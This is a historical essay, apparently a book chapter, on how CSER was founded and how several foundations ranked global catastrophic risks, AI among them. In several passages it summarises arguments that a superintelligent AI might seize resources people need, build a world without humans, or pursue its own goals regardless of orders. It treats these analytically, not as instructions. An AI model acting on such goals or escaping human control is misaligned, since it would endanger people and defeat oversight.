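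The founders agreed that scientists were neglecting some possible catastrophes because the ideas sounded strange, and that Cambridge could make the subject respectable. These were good reasons to start a research centre, even without agreement on which danger was worst, but they gave little guidance on what the centre should study first.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

On 30 August 2011 Tallinn told a conference in Copenhagen that machines more intelligent than people might wipe out humanity. According to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post written the next day, he had no doubt that such machines would arrive in the near future, and he wished more people would think about the danger. The blogger expected AI to take much longer, doubted that an intelligent species would destroy life without a reason, and admitted that he or she did not take the subject very seriously.

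Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen that summer and asked what he was working on. In his New York Times essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as his chance of dying of heart disease or cancer. The University of Cambridge had published a slightly stronger account in November 2012, in which Price remembered Tallinn saying that in his pessimistic moments he felt *more* likely to die from AI than from either disease.

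Heart disease and cancer each cause roughly a fifth of deaths in rich countries. If Tallinn meant the comparison literally, he put his own chance of dying in an AI accident at about 20%. The median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 in the 2008 Oxford survey was 5%. The two figures are not directly comparable. An AI accident could kill Tallinn without killing everyone, which would make his figure higher, but he was considering only the rest of his own life, which would make it lower. Price added that Tallinn was not always so gloomy, so the remark is better evidence of how seriously he took the danger than of a considered forecast.

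Price already knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion, but Tallinn was the first person he had met from the software business who found it so pressing and spent much of his time trying to improve the odds of a good outcome. Tallinn's worries extended beyond AI. At the 2011 Singularity Summit, io9 reported, he warned that individuals and small groups with powerful technologies would increasingly determine the future, and that society was bad at predicting the consequences. Rees had been saying much the same about biology.

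Price was about to move to Cambridge to take up a professorship named after Bertrand Russell, who spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons. He knew Rees, then master of Trinity College, and thought he could bring Rees and Tallinn together. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) dated the plan for a centre to conversations among the three of them and others in spring 2012.

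By the end of June they had announced the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. Their founding statement, which appears in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), named four sources of danger: AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and the possible extreme effects of climate change. AI came first on the list, but the founders did not say it mattered most. They had recruited eight advisers, none of whom held a post in AI research. The advisers included Bostrom, the geneticist George Church and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, an expert on the public understanding of risk.

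Price wrote in his essay that the founders shared a concern with existential risks, which they defined roughly as catastrophic risks to humanity that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. They left out asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which they considered better studied and probably less dangerous.

### Price: no grounds for confidence

In CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (August 2012), Price and Tallinn quoted the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who was asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people and replied, "Yes, but only briefly." They also compared AI to a suspicious package that might blow up, except that people have some influence over what this package will contain. Their attitude resembled that of police, who treat an abandoned bag as a possible bomb even though most are harmless, because checking takes little effort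 and a mistake could kill people.

Price made a fuller argument in the New York Times, which rests on three propositions:

1. The level and shape of human intelligence are products of biological accidents and constraints. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, for example, and run on a limited supply of energy.
2. This intelligence has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and it accounts for humanity's success.
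3. Technology will probably offer a way around the biological constraints, either by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

Price compared human intelligence to a mountain that towers over the surrounding landscape, where people have always lived. Technology might now change the mountain or build higher ones. Humans would then lose the advantage that lets them control their environment, and another species might harm them without hating them. He told the university that gorillas are going extinct because people manage the environment to suit themselves, not because people are hostile to them.

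Price expected most resistance to the third proposition. Some critics said that nobody had a clear idea what intelligence is. Price answered that what it does matters more, and that people stand out mainly because they control their environment so well. He argued that a machine that did this better would be dangerous even if it could never write philosophy. His example was an automated furniture factory that discovers it can raise its output enormously by seizing resources people need to live.

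He told people who thought machines could never match the brain that the brain is a physical object whose workings people can study and, at least in principle, copy. He also asked them how far they thought AI could get. If a machine could do what a fish or an early mammal does, he wanted them to say which later step in evolution no machine could match, and he had no idea what a good answer would be.

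These replies are effective against the claim that machine intelligence is impossible, but they are much less help in judging when it will arrive or whether it will be dangerous. Price dealt with both questions by shifting the burden of proof. He saw no compelling grounds for confidence that people would survive the change in reasonable shape, and he asked whether his readers would bet their grandchildren's lives on AI never getting that far. This uncertainty is a reason to investigate, but it does not make disaster likely. Price had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi.

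Price's essay therefore supports only part of the case for putting AI first. He argued that superintelligence was possible, and the furniture factory illustrates how its goals might be unsafe by default. He did not claim that a friendly AI would remove other dangers, or that a year of work on AI would do more good than a year of work on pandemics.

He ended with Tallinn's comparison to a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if an accident is unlikely. The comparison is too favourable to AI safety research as it stood in 2013. A seat belt is cheap and crash records show how well it works, but nobody had comparable evidence about any method of making a superintelligence safe.

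Price also acknowledged disagreement among the people he had met. A Cambridge zoologist was most worried about designer bacteria and considered the risk from AI far-fetched by comparison. The zoologist admitted being no expert, but pointed to evidence that in many fields even experts do little better than chance. If so, that is a reason to distrust both confident warnings about AI and confident dismissals of the risk.

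### Rees: biology before AI

Rees set out his view in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in America as *Our Final Hour*. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, he explained that he saw a 50% chance of a setback to civilization during the coming century as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would die. The book is famous for this figure, but people often misreport it. io9 later made the much gloomier claim that it was humanity's chance of surviving until the next century.

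Rees was most alarmed by "bio-error or bio-terror", according to *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, The Independent's review of his book. In 2002 he bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. Covid-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, but scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory.

His reasoning concerned how many people would be able to cause a disaster. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) contrasted nuclear weapons, which only a handful of leaders controlled, with technologies that might give ordinary citizens similar destructive power. One person with the mentality of someone who writes computer viruses would be enough, without a terrorist network. For example, if a million people could each release a deadly virus, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance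 of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be about 63%.

The article does not mention AI, though the book did. *End of the world?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists superintelligent computers among the book's main new hazards, along with engineered pathogens and runaway nanomachines. But the argument about lone individuals fits biology much better than it fits the Singularity Institute's picture of AI, in which the danger comes from a single system that its makers may have built with good intentions.

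When the Cambridge project began, Rees became more reluctant to compare hazards. He told io9 in 2012 that it would be premature to pick one threat over another because "we just don't know". His odds for the century were about the same as before. In a 2013 speech to the British Science Festival, he described nuclear war as the main global risk of the previous century and then turned to newer risks. The NZ Herald listed these as bioterrorism, pandemics spread by air travel, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and intelligent computers that turn hostile.

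In January 2014 Rees began *The overlooked risks that threaten our world* by telling the World Economic Forum that people should worry less about the middle of the range of climate forecasts and more about the small chance of extreme warming. He next discussed cyberattacks and failures of communications networks, and then, "more speculatively", viruses made in home laboratories and AI smarter than people.

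Rees consistently acknowledged AI as a possible risk, described it as speculative or distant, and never put it at the top of his lists, though the order of a list is weak evidence of a ranking. Where he placed biological risks depended on the period he had in mind. In Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, a May 2015 interview, he put biological error and terror highest on his personal list for the next 10 to 20 years. He said of AI only that the experts disagreed widely, with some expecting a machine with a mind of its own before 2050 and others calling this very remote.

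Rees and Tallinn also seem to have had different outcomes in mind. Rees was mostly concerned with a severe setback to civilization, while Tallinn was talking about human extinction. Rees could therefore have accepted the Oxford survey's estimates, which put AI above engineered pandemics only as a cause of extinction, and still put biology first. This difference cannot fully explain their priorities, because Tallinn also thought AI had a good chance of killing him personally. Although Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, his main worry would count as an existential risk only if civilization never recovered.

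### Unfamiliar risks and improbable ones

Rees's favorite defense of the centre was the maxim "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable." He used it in the 2015 interview, and in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?* (2021) he credited it to the forecaster Nate Silver. In January 2014, he had already taken an example from Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, he said, nobody had really thought about people flying planes into buildings, so nobody recognized the warning signs at a flying school.

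The maxim corrects a common error. The absence of past disasters is weak evidence about a technology that does not exist yet, but people find it hard to pay attention to dangers that have never occurred and may treat that absence as evidence of safety. In their statement of June 2012, the founders went further and called the difficulty of assessing the risks "a cause for concern" in itself, given how much is at stake.

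That step is reasonable, though it may look like turning ignorance into evidence. Suppose someone can't tell whether a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, and finds the two equally plausible. The overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000, which is half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, so the higher figure largely determines the estimate. The uncertainty also makes research valuable, because finding out which figure is right would change how much effort the hazard deserves.

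So the argument justifies study but not putting AI first, since it applies just as well to designer bacteria, runaway nanomachines and any other danger without a history. Nor does it show that unfamiliar risks as a group should come before familiar ones, since a danger may be familiar because it has already proved to be real. Armies have thousands of nuclear weapons and have used two on cities, whereas in 2013 nobody knew whether anyone could build a superintelligence.

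Rees's example has a similar weakness, because the one neglected scenario that came true is easy to pick out in hindsight. A list made before 2001 would have included many others that never happened, and investigating them all would have taken people away from other work.

In the 2015 interview Rees also said that the centre would have earned its keep if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by one part in a million. The arithmetic supports him. One millionth of the 7.3 billion people alive in 2015 is 7,300, so if the centre spent £10 million to reduce the chance of extinction by that much, it would pay less than £1,400 per life, even without counting future generations. But the same calculation supports any project that could reduce any extinction risk by as much, and nobody could measure such a small change to check whether it had happened.

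A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology noted that Rees himself had compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth pursuing. Rees had applied it to tiny self-copying machines that devour everything, a risk the reviewer put at zero. If a hazard can be listed just because someone can imagine it and the stakes are very large, the list is endless, and somebody has to remove the hazards that don't belong.

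Rees accepted this. He wanted the centre to compile a register of new risks and separate those worth thinking about from those that people could confidently leave to science fiction. The centre would set priorities only after this research. That makes sense for a large institute, but a centre with one shared employee has to choose which hazard to examine first, and in practice that choice depends on who is available and what donors will fund.

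### Terminators and respectability

News organizations focused on AI. When the university announced the planned centre in November 2012, the BBC headlined its story *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, illustrated it with a picture from *The Terminator*, and described the films' rogue computer system, Skynet, before quoting any of the founders. Price was much less dramatic, and worried about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

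Reports also differed on what the centre would study. The World listed the "four greatest threats" as climate change, AI, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. Newshub's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* listed the same four and attributed them to the Huffington Post. UPI's *Study of risks to humankind proposed* (2012) listed five and called AI "a particular focus".

| | AI | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology | Climate change | Nuclear war |
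|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' statement, June 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| University of Cambridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The World and Newshub | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| UPI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BBC | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The university's list matches the founders' own. Neither includes nuclear war, probably because the founders were stressing new dangers and nuclear weapons were nearly 70 years old. The version that names four greatest threats includes nuclear war but not nanotechnology. The BBC's list omits AI, although its headline was about AI.

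The university's own announcement, like the journalists' coverage, emphasized AI. It listed AI last, with the words "and even artificial intelligence", but devoted most of its text to the subject. It opened with I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion and quoted Price at length on the risk of a disastrous "Pandora's box" moment. A reader could easily have concluded that the other dangers were secondary.

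Price thought that the comparison with science fiction was part of the danger. He told the university that if some of these risks were significant, their exclusion from "serious" investigation for sociological reasons made matters worse. In his 2022 account, he recalled telling Rees in 2012 that some of the topics had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey", and that Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. The memory is probably accurate, because a Newshub report from November 2012 quotes a description of AI risk as "a flakey concern".

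The founders therefore planned to use the reputations of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to make neglected risks more respectable to study. If eminent people studied such a risk publicly, other scientists could do so without embarrassment. Their work would also help determine which risks deserved attention and which could stay on the fringe.

#### The reputation trap

Price later developed the idea into a general account of how scientists avoid certain subjects. He describes a "reputation trap", in which a subject has such a bad name that anyone who approaches it with an open mind risks getting one too. Respected scientists stay away, so those who still work on the subject have little chance to prove their case, however good their evidence. The trap is also hard to detect, because a scientist who asks whether the barriers are too high already looks suspect.

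In ordinary science, the harm from ridiculing an unwelcome finding is usually delay. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren endured ridicule before they won a Nobel Prize for discovering that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and patients presumably waited longer for better treatment. Price argued that the same delay could be disastrous if the finding revealed a new way for a pandemic to start.

Price's main example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can occur near room temperature. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced it in 1989, but other laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and most physicists came to regard it as pseudoscience. In 2011 Price and a physicist friend compared two improbable reports from Italy, an engineer's claim to have built a cold fusion reactor and a respectable team's claim to have detected particles traveling faster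 than light. The friend found the second claim more believable because of who had made it. Price favored the first because it would contradict less of established physics, and they bet a dinner on it. A badly tightened optical lead turned out to have caused the faster-than-light result.

The episode shows that a good reputation does not prevent mistakes, but it does not vindicate the reactor. A bad reputation often fairly reflects past failures, and a scientist who ignored reputation altogether would waste much of a career on ideas that fail. Price and his colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that far more fringe proposals had failed than had later succeeded.

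Cold fusion is also easier to test than AI risk. A laboratory can measure whether a reactor gives off more energy than it takes in, but in 2012 nobody could run an experiment to see whether a superintelligence would be safe. Respectable people could therefore study the question for years without settling it, while their reputations might make the risk seem better established than it was. Cambridge's name could protect a neglected idea without showing that it was right.

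The account is more useful for explaining why AI risk got so little attention. It applies Yudkowsky's point about the silence of AI researchers to science in general. The "mavericks" invited to a 2017 CSER workshop worked on nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion as well as AI.

### Was AI the main topic from the start?

In a chronology of ideas about superintelligence in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) writes under 2012 that Rees, Price and Tallinn founded CSER with the dangers of AI "as its main topic". Pueyo cites the centre's home page from December 2015 and a 2012 Huffington Post article with a headline about the group wanting "to examine evil computers".

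The claim is a fair description of the centre's publicity, but the mandate was broader than AI. Tallinn and Price came together over AI, and it dominated both the university's announcement and Price's essay. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, Tallinn also made a generous donation to set up the centre. But the same page gives the centre's focus as extinction-level threats from developing technologies in general. The founders' statement named three sources of danger besides AI, and Price wrote that they wanted to improve the odds on AI "as about others".

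For the first few years there was little research that could settle the question. In 2013 the NZ Herald described the centre as a loose coalition of scholars. Rees called it "still embryonic" and hoped to announce major funding within the year. The article came with a list of six disaster scenarios: "malign computers", cyberattacks, bioterrorism, food shortages, pandemics and runaway climate change.

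Even so, expectations were high. Bostrom had told io9 in 2012 that a successful Cambridge centre might increase the world's total effort on securing humanity's long-term future by a fifth, which implies that the existing effort was very small.

The large grant came in 2015, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, for a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk, a title that covered dangerous technology in general. One of its five subprojects was on the culture of science, and grew out of the founders' early discussions of flaky subjects. Price quotes the application, which repeated the argument from unfamiliarity: researchers should consider a wide range of risks at first, because wrongly dismissing a real danger would do so much harm.

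Cambridge gained a separate centre for AI the following year, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Price was its academic director from 2016 to 2021. Rees was also affiliated with it, as was Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that Yudkowsky had praised for discussing AI's risks. In *We need the best of human intelligence*, Russell, Rees and colleagues called making thinking machines safe and beneficial one of the great challenges of the century, too large for any single institution, company or country.

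The new centre is evidence of strong interest in AI, and it is also one reason CSER did not have to become an AI institute. The two centres still overlapped, since CSER continued to work on AI and two of its founders belonged to both. But the founder who had written most about AI now led an organization devoted to it, while Rees went on describing CSER in broader terms. In *Watching the doomsday clock together*, Rees (2017) wrote that CSER's job was to decide which extreme threats were credible and which were just science fiction. He discussed fragile networks, pandemics, cyberattacks and biotechnology before AI, which he called a longer-term concern of "some experts".

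The centre's scope also grew beyond what Price had described in 2013. In undated interviews that the Templeton World Charity Foundation published about its grant, CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, defined existential risk to include asteroid impacts. Asked which threats kept him awake, he named nuclear war first, which the founding statement had left out, then climate change and the loss of species. He expected biotechnology and AI to pose important threats in the future.

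He called AI "something of an x factor". He said existing systems were not capable enough to cause a global catastrophe, but those of 20 to 50 years later might be very different. He also reported that hardly any experts expected true general AI in less than 20 years. Progress since then has made that forecast look much too slow.

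## What counted as a global threat: the Skoll fund, the Global Challenges Foundation and the Lifeboat Foundation

Rees wanted the Cambridge centre to sort credible threats from science fiction. Three organizations with broad mandates published lists of the threats they took seriously, and each treated AI differently. The Skoll Global Threats Fund named five threats and left AI out. The Global Challenges Foundation was mainly concerned with climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, but in 2015 it published a list of twelve risks that included AI. The Lifeboat Foundation had AI in its mission statement by 2006, though it expected engineered viruses and nanotechnology to become dangerous sooner.

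Each organization had its own rule for which threats to list. These rules explain some of the differences between the lists, but the interests of the people who compiled them probably explain more.

### The Skoll fund's tests

The Skoll fund, led by its president, Larry Brilliant, had $100 million to spend on climate change, pandemics, water scarcity, nuclear proliferation and Middle East conflict. Its undated profile on Devex, a website for people who work in international development, contains something close to a rule for choosing such threats: a global threat can cause vast harm, no country can solve it alone, and it is likely to become much harder to manage without serious progress within five to ten years.

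There is no sign that the fund's staff scored candidate threats against these tests, but applying them to AI as it stood in 2010 at least shows whether the tests themselves would have ruled it out.

AI met the fund's criterion for scale, because the fund asked only whether a threat could cause such harm. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey thought AI and natural pandemics equally likely to kill a billion people, and pandemics were on the fund's list. But they thought natural pandemics six times as likely as AI to kill a million. A disaster of that size could satisfy the fund's definition, so the definition favored threats that often do serious harm over threats that might one day kill everyone.

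People who worried about AI disagreed about whether one country could solve the problem. A careless project anywhere might endanger everyone, which suggests that governments would have to act together. But Yudkowsky's plan required only one capable group to build a friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one. If he was right, a single country or a well-funded charity could have solved the problem. AI would then have failed the fund's test, but that should have made it more attractive to a donor, because a problem is easier to solve if it doesn't need a treaty.

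The test of urgency was how soon work had to start, not how soon a catastrophe would happen. Climate change passes this test because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so every year of delay leaves a bigger problem. The evidence on AI in 2010 could have led a reasonable program officer to either conclusion. The Singularity Institute would not predict when superintelligence would arrive, and it conceded that reducing the risk would get easier as advanced AI came closer. But Yudkowsky thought researchers needed about ten years of training before they could do outstanding work, which favored starting early. AI has advanced so much since then that an early start looks far more sensible now than it did in 2010.

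The tests therefore did not exclude AI, and they did not clearly justify everything the fund included. In one online discussion, two readers debated the fund's choices, and neither complained that AI was missing. The first called it silly to single out the Middle East, which seemed dangerous to the whole world only as a possible trigger of nuclear proliferation. This reader also thought that water shortages would at most limit population growth, that meaningful action on climate change was unlikely while its consequences were unclear, and that pandemics were nothing new, which left nuclear proliferation as the only global risk worth addressing. The second replied that an old danger still needs attention, and that the world seemed merely to have been lucky since the influenza of 1918. Covid-19 has since vindicated that reply. The objection about the Middle East is harder to answer, because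 a regional war would do most of its harm within the region unless it spread or became nuclear.

### What Brilliant thought the threats had in common

In *How to prevent the next global crisis*, Brilliant (2010) described five features that the fund's threats shared. Experts struggle to communicate the threats, their size is uncertain, and each is fairly improbable. Dealing with them takes strong leaders and institutions, and voters willing to accept sacrifices now for benefits that may be a generation away.

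Brilliant used influenza to explain the difficulty with improbable threats. Four years before the swine flu pandemic, he and his colleagues asked leading influenza experts how likely a serious pandemic was within ten years. As a group, the experts answered 10%. Brilliant pointed out that nobody can respond by making "a 10% effort" to prevent a pandemic. Whether a 10% risk deserves attention depends on whether it threatens dozens of people or hundreds of millions.

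His solution was to consider the threats together. Suppose that severe drought, sudden warming, a highly lethal pandemic and nuclear terrorism each have a 10% chance of happening in the next decade, and that they are independent. The chance of at least one is then about 34%, which is hard to ignore. This is a good reason to prepare for catastrophes in general, but not for these four in particular, because adding any fifth independent threat with the same odds would raise the total to 41%.

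AI risk had most of the features Brilliant described. It was uncertain, hard to explain and easy for voters to ignore. He also looked beyond the fund's five areas, mentioning the financial crisis, failures of global governance and disruptions of trade, which a World Economic Forum committee he sat on was discussing. But he did not mention AI, and neither did the fund in its January 2010 announcement or its Devex profile. There is no known record of anyone at the fund considering AI, so its absence is not evidence that they found the argument weak.

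The founders' backgrounds are a more likely explanation. Jeff Skoll's film company had produced *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary in which Al Gore warned about climate change. Brilliant was an epidemiologist who had helped lead the successful campaign against smallpox in India. Climate change and pandemics became the fund's most developed areas.

### Where the Skoll fund's money went

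The fund gave away $67 million from 2010 to 2016, according to InfluenceWatch, which used a database of tax filings. InfluenceWatch is an openly partisan website that sorts many of the recipients by their politics. The table instead groups some of the larger named recipients by threat.

| Threat | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Climate Reality Project, Climate Nexus, Energy Foundation, RepublicEn | $12.8 million |
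| Pandemics | Task Force for Global Health, Chiang Mai University, Children's Hospital of Boston, International Society for Infectious Diseases | $7.9 million |
| Nuclear weapons | Ploughshares Fund, Global Zero, Center for a New American Security | $3.9 million |
| Middle East conflict | J Street Education Fund | $1.3 million |
| Water scarcity | None identified | |
| AI | None identified | |

The Climate Reality Project, which Gore founded and led, received $10 million, or 15% of everything the fund gave. RepublicEn, whose director was a former Republican congressman, received $600,000 to promote a carbon tax, a grant that fits the fund's stated interest in coalitions of "strange bedfellows". Much of the pandemic money paid for systems to detect outbreaks quickly, including $2.1 million for a program at Chiang Mai University in Thailand.

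The recipients that InfluenceWatch names account for only about half of the $67 million, so a cause's absence from the table is weak evidence that the fund didn't support it. For example, water scarcity was one of the fund's official areas, yet none of the named recipients is obviously a water organization. About $17 million went to recipients that InfluenceWatch did not classify. That money could include a grant for AI, but nothing suggests that it does.

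### How the Skoll fund changed its approach

At first the Skoll fund looked for solutions that would work against several threats. It wrote in its Devex profile that global threats share causes, challenges and potentially cures. It hoped to improve governance, risk communication, cooperation between groups, access to information, and incentives for long-term thinking. This resembled the work across risks that Baum wanted, and the fund had far more money for it.

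The fund later concluded that its initial strategy was wrong and began to tackle the threats individually, according to Giving Evidence's *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017), a review of the fund's closing report. The fund's experience is a warning for anyone who expects one set of measures to reduce every danger. The evidence is limited, though, because improving public communication is very different from storing grain or building bunkers. The fund had also hired experts on particular threats, who may have been better prepared to work on their own subjects than across all of them.

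The fund also closed its Middle East program after a few years, saying it "was unlikely to have any measurable impact in the near term". The reviewer, a friend of the program's director, wrote that the director gave a different account of the closure. The reviewer also thought it was a mistake to require measurable impact in the near term. Peace talks in Colombia, for example, took four years and probably produced few visible results until they succeeded.

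The fund's profile did not require measurable progress in the near term, which would have been the hardest test for AI to pass. A grant for Friendly AI research in 2010 would have paid for papers, and nobody could have measured whether they made a future superintelligence safer. A disease detection program can at least record how quickly it finds an outbreak. Donors who want this kind of evidence will tend to choose familiar threats, even if they have no objection to the argument for including AI.

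The fund closed at the end of 2017, after spending its $100 million. Its pandemic work continued as Ending Pandemics and its climate work as the Climate Advocacy Lab, while the Skoll Foundation took back the work on peace and security. The fund's experience influenced the foundation's later strategy of working more closely with intermediaries, according to Devex's *The Skoll Foundation broadens its strategy beyond social entrepreneurs*.

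The closing report was only 18 pages long. As Giving Evidence complained, it described some successful grants without explaining why the fund chose those examples or what share of all its grants succeeded. It therefore gives donors little help in deciding whether the five threats were a good choice.

### How AI joined the Global Challenges Foundation's list

The Global Challenges Foundation focused mainly on climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, and on how poverty and population growth made them worse. It wanted an international body with the power to make decisions to address these threats, so it looked for ways to develop the United Nations and other forms of global governance.

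AI joined these concerns through a collaboration with Oxford. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, divided twelve risks into four groups:

- **Current:** extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemics and the collapse of the global economic or social system
- **From outside human control:** major asteroid impacts and super-volcanoes
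- **Emerging:** synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and unknown consequences
- **Global policy:** bad global governance in the future

Dennis Pamlin managed the project for the foundation. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the chapter on the twelve risks under Pamlin's direction. Bostrom had made the collaboration possible, and Baum helped develop the method for selecting risks.

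The Global Challenges Foundation's report *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* started with academic literature and kept only the hazards that at least one estimate suggested could have an "infinite impact", meaning the end of all human life or a permanent collapse of civilization into great suffering. It then removed hazards that people could do nothing about, compared the remaining list with the priorities of leading organizations, and had experts review it.

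The rule excluded tsunamis and chemical pollution because their effects were too limited. It also excluded nearby gamma-ray bursts, huge explosions in space, because nobody could prevent them or reduce the damage. Population growth did not get its own entry because Pamlin and Armstrong covered it under climate change and ecological catastrophe.

This rule favored AI much more than the Skoll fund's tests did, because Pamlin and Armstrong asked about the worst plausible outcome, and the literature on superintelligence was largely about human extinction. Water scarcity and conflict in the Middle East could do enormous harm without ending civilization, and neither has its own entry among the twelve. The two lists could differ even if everyone agreed on the facts, because the Skoll fund asked what could cause worldwide suffering, while Pamlin and Armstrong asked what could end civilization.

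The foundation's choice of collaborators also favored AI. It held a workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in January 2014 and another the next day at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. Pamlin and Armstrong thanked 23 other contributors, seven of whom held posts at the institute. The workshop participants removed nothing from the list and added the collapse of the global system. Climate scientists and diplomats using the same written rule might have searched different literature and found less to say about AI.

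#### What the entry on AI claimed

The AI entry repeats much of the argument for putting AI first, including the claim that an extremely intelligent AI would have reason to build a world without people unless its goals protected them. Pamlin and Armstrong called AI "a unique risk" because they thought extinction was more likely than lesser harm. The Oxford survey had shown a similar pattern.

They also accepted that a powerful AI could easily combat most of the other eleven risks. They suggested that copying human brains into computers might make the problem easier, because the resulting minds would be properly human. They left open whether one AI would dominate or many would develop together, the question that divided Yudkowsky and Hanson. They listed that question among five factors that would determine the size of the risk, along with the reliability of predictions about AI and whether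 anyone could control it.

Pamlin and Armstrong compared this kind of risk to a scare during the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller had calculated that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end human life. Other physicists checked his work and concluded he was wrong, although they still recommended further study. The comparison is a good argument for taking strange dangers seriously. But AI was harder to assess, because the physicists could calculate from tested theories and measurements, while researchers in 2015 had no superintelligence to measure.

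#### Why twelve risks did not make a ranking

The twelve entries have the same format, but the risks differ enormously in probability. Pamlin and Armstrong cite estimates of about 10% for the chance of a deliberate or accidental nuclear conflict over the next century or so. They say that asteroids at least five kilometers across hit the Earth about once every 20 million years, which works out to 0.0005% per century. By these figures, a nuclear conflict is about 20,000 times as likely as such an impact. The two events are not equally destructive, but the comparison shows that being on the list is a poor guide to where money should go.

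Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates of infinite impact are also hard to rank. The lowest is 0.00003%, the widest ranges from 0 to 10%, and some risks have no estimate. Most of the estimates cover 100 years, but the one for climate change covers 200. Pamlin and Armstrong called the figures placeholders and planned to improve them. A range of 0 to 10% reflects the uncertainty, but a donor could use it to justify either making a risk the top priority or ignoring it.

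They intended the list mainly to get decision-makers to acknowledge that such risks exist, see what people were already doing about them and work together, rather than to guide spending. Their ten suggestions included early warning systems, better risk assessment and possibly a Global Risk Organisation. These fit the foundation's existing belief in international decision-making, so it could add AI to its subjects without changing its main remedy. In contrast, the Singularity Institute wanted to fund technical research on an AI's goals, which no international body could replace.

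The foundation also printed a notice that the opinions were the authors' and not necessarily its own. By publishing the list, it showed that it thought AI deserved a place in the discussion, but not that it accepted every claim in Armstrong's chapter. Szombatfalvy created the foundation in 2012, but the workshops did not take place until January 2014, so the list is not evidence of what the foundation thought when it began.

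#### AI in the foundation's December 2025 report

The Global Challenges Foundation later kept AI on its list of threats but changed what it meant by the risk. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, published on 15 December 2025, covers climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, the use of AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) summarizes the five threats.

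The 2015 list had mentioned AI in warfare, but most of its entry concerned a superintelligence that people could not control. The new framing concerns how armed forces use AI, which is closer to the foundation's original concern with political violence. An army might, for example, rely on a faulty system when deciding whether it is under attack. Governments could respond with familiar tools such as treaties, limits on automation and rules about who may order an attack. But those tools would not address the main concern of the 2015 entry, an AI that pursues its own goals regardless of any army's orders.

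Environmental risks have remained prominent. Johan Rockström, an environmental scientist, advised on the structure and method of the 2015 report as a member of the foundation's board, and he co-wrote a section of the new report on the stability of the Earth's natural systems. The foundation also funds the Earth Commission, which he co-chairs.

### The Lifeboat Foundation: biology first, AI later

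The Lifeboat Foundation aimed to reduce the chance of human extinction, which it considered the most valuable thing people could do. According to a late-2006 copy of its Wikipedia article, it generally focused on risks that could wipe out all life rather than part of it. The foundation interpreted this demanding rule generously.

In October 2005 Eric Klien, the founder of the Lifeboat Foundation, invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to join its advisory board. At the time, Aaronson understood it mainly as a group that wanted to build a "space ark" in case self-copying nanorobots destroyed life on Earth. He declined and published his reasons in *Missing the boat* (Aaronson, 2005). He thought the nanorobot risk was small, and he was more worried about climate change, the loss of forests and freshwater, and nuclear proliferation. His list is close to that of the Skoll fund, which was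 created four years later.

Aaronson also argued that nobody could tell which precautions would help against such unlikely events, and that some might make matters worse. For instance, a space ark might reveal humanity's existence to hostile aliens, and the only weapon that could defeat them might be the nanorobots that people had banned as a precaution. He did not think this likely, but he had no idea whether it was less likely than the disaster the ark was meant to protect against.

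This objection applies to some precautions more than others. Searching for asteroids is unlikely to cause an impact, but research on powerful technology might make it arrive sooner. Early AI safety work therefore had to overcome Aaronson's objection as well as doubts about the size of the risk. When a reader suggested that an ark would also protect people against the dangers Aaronson took seriously, he replied that building a working ark was unlikely, since people had not even shown interest in settling Antarctica permanently, which would be much easier.

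#### The order in the foundation's FAQ

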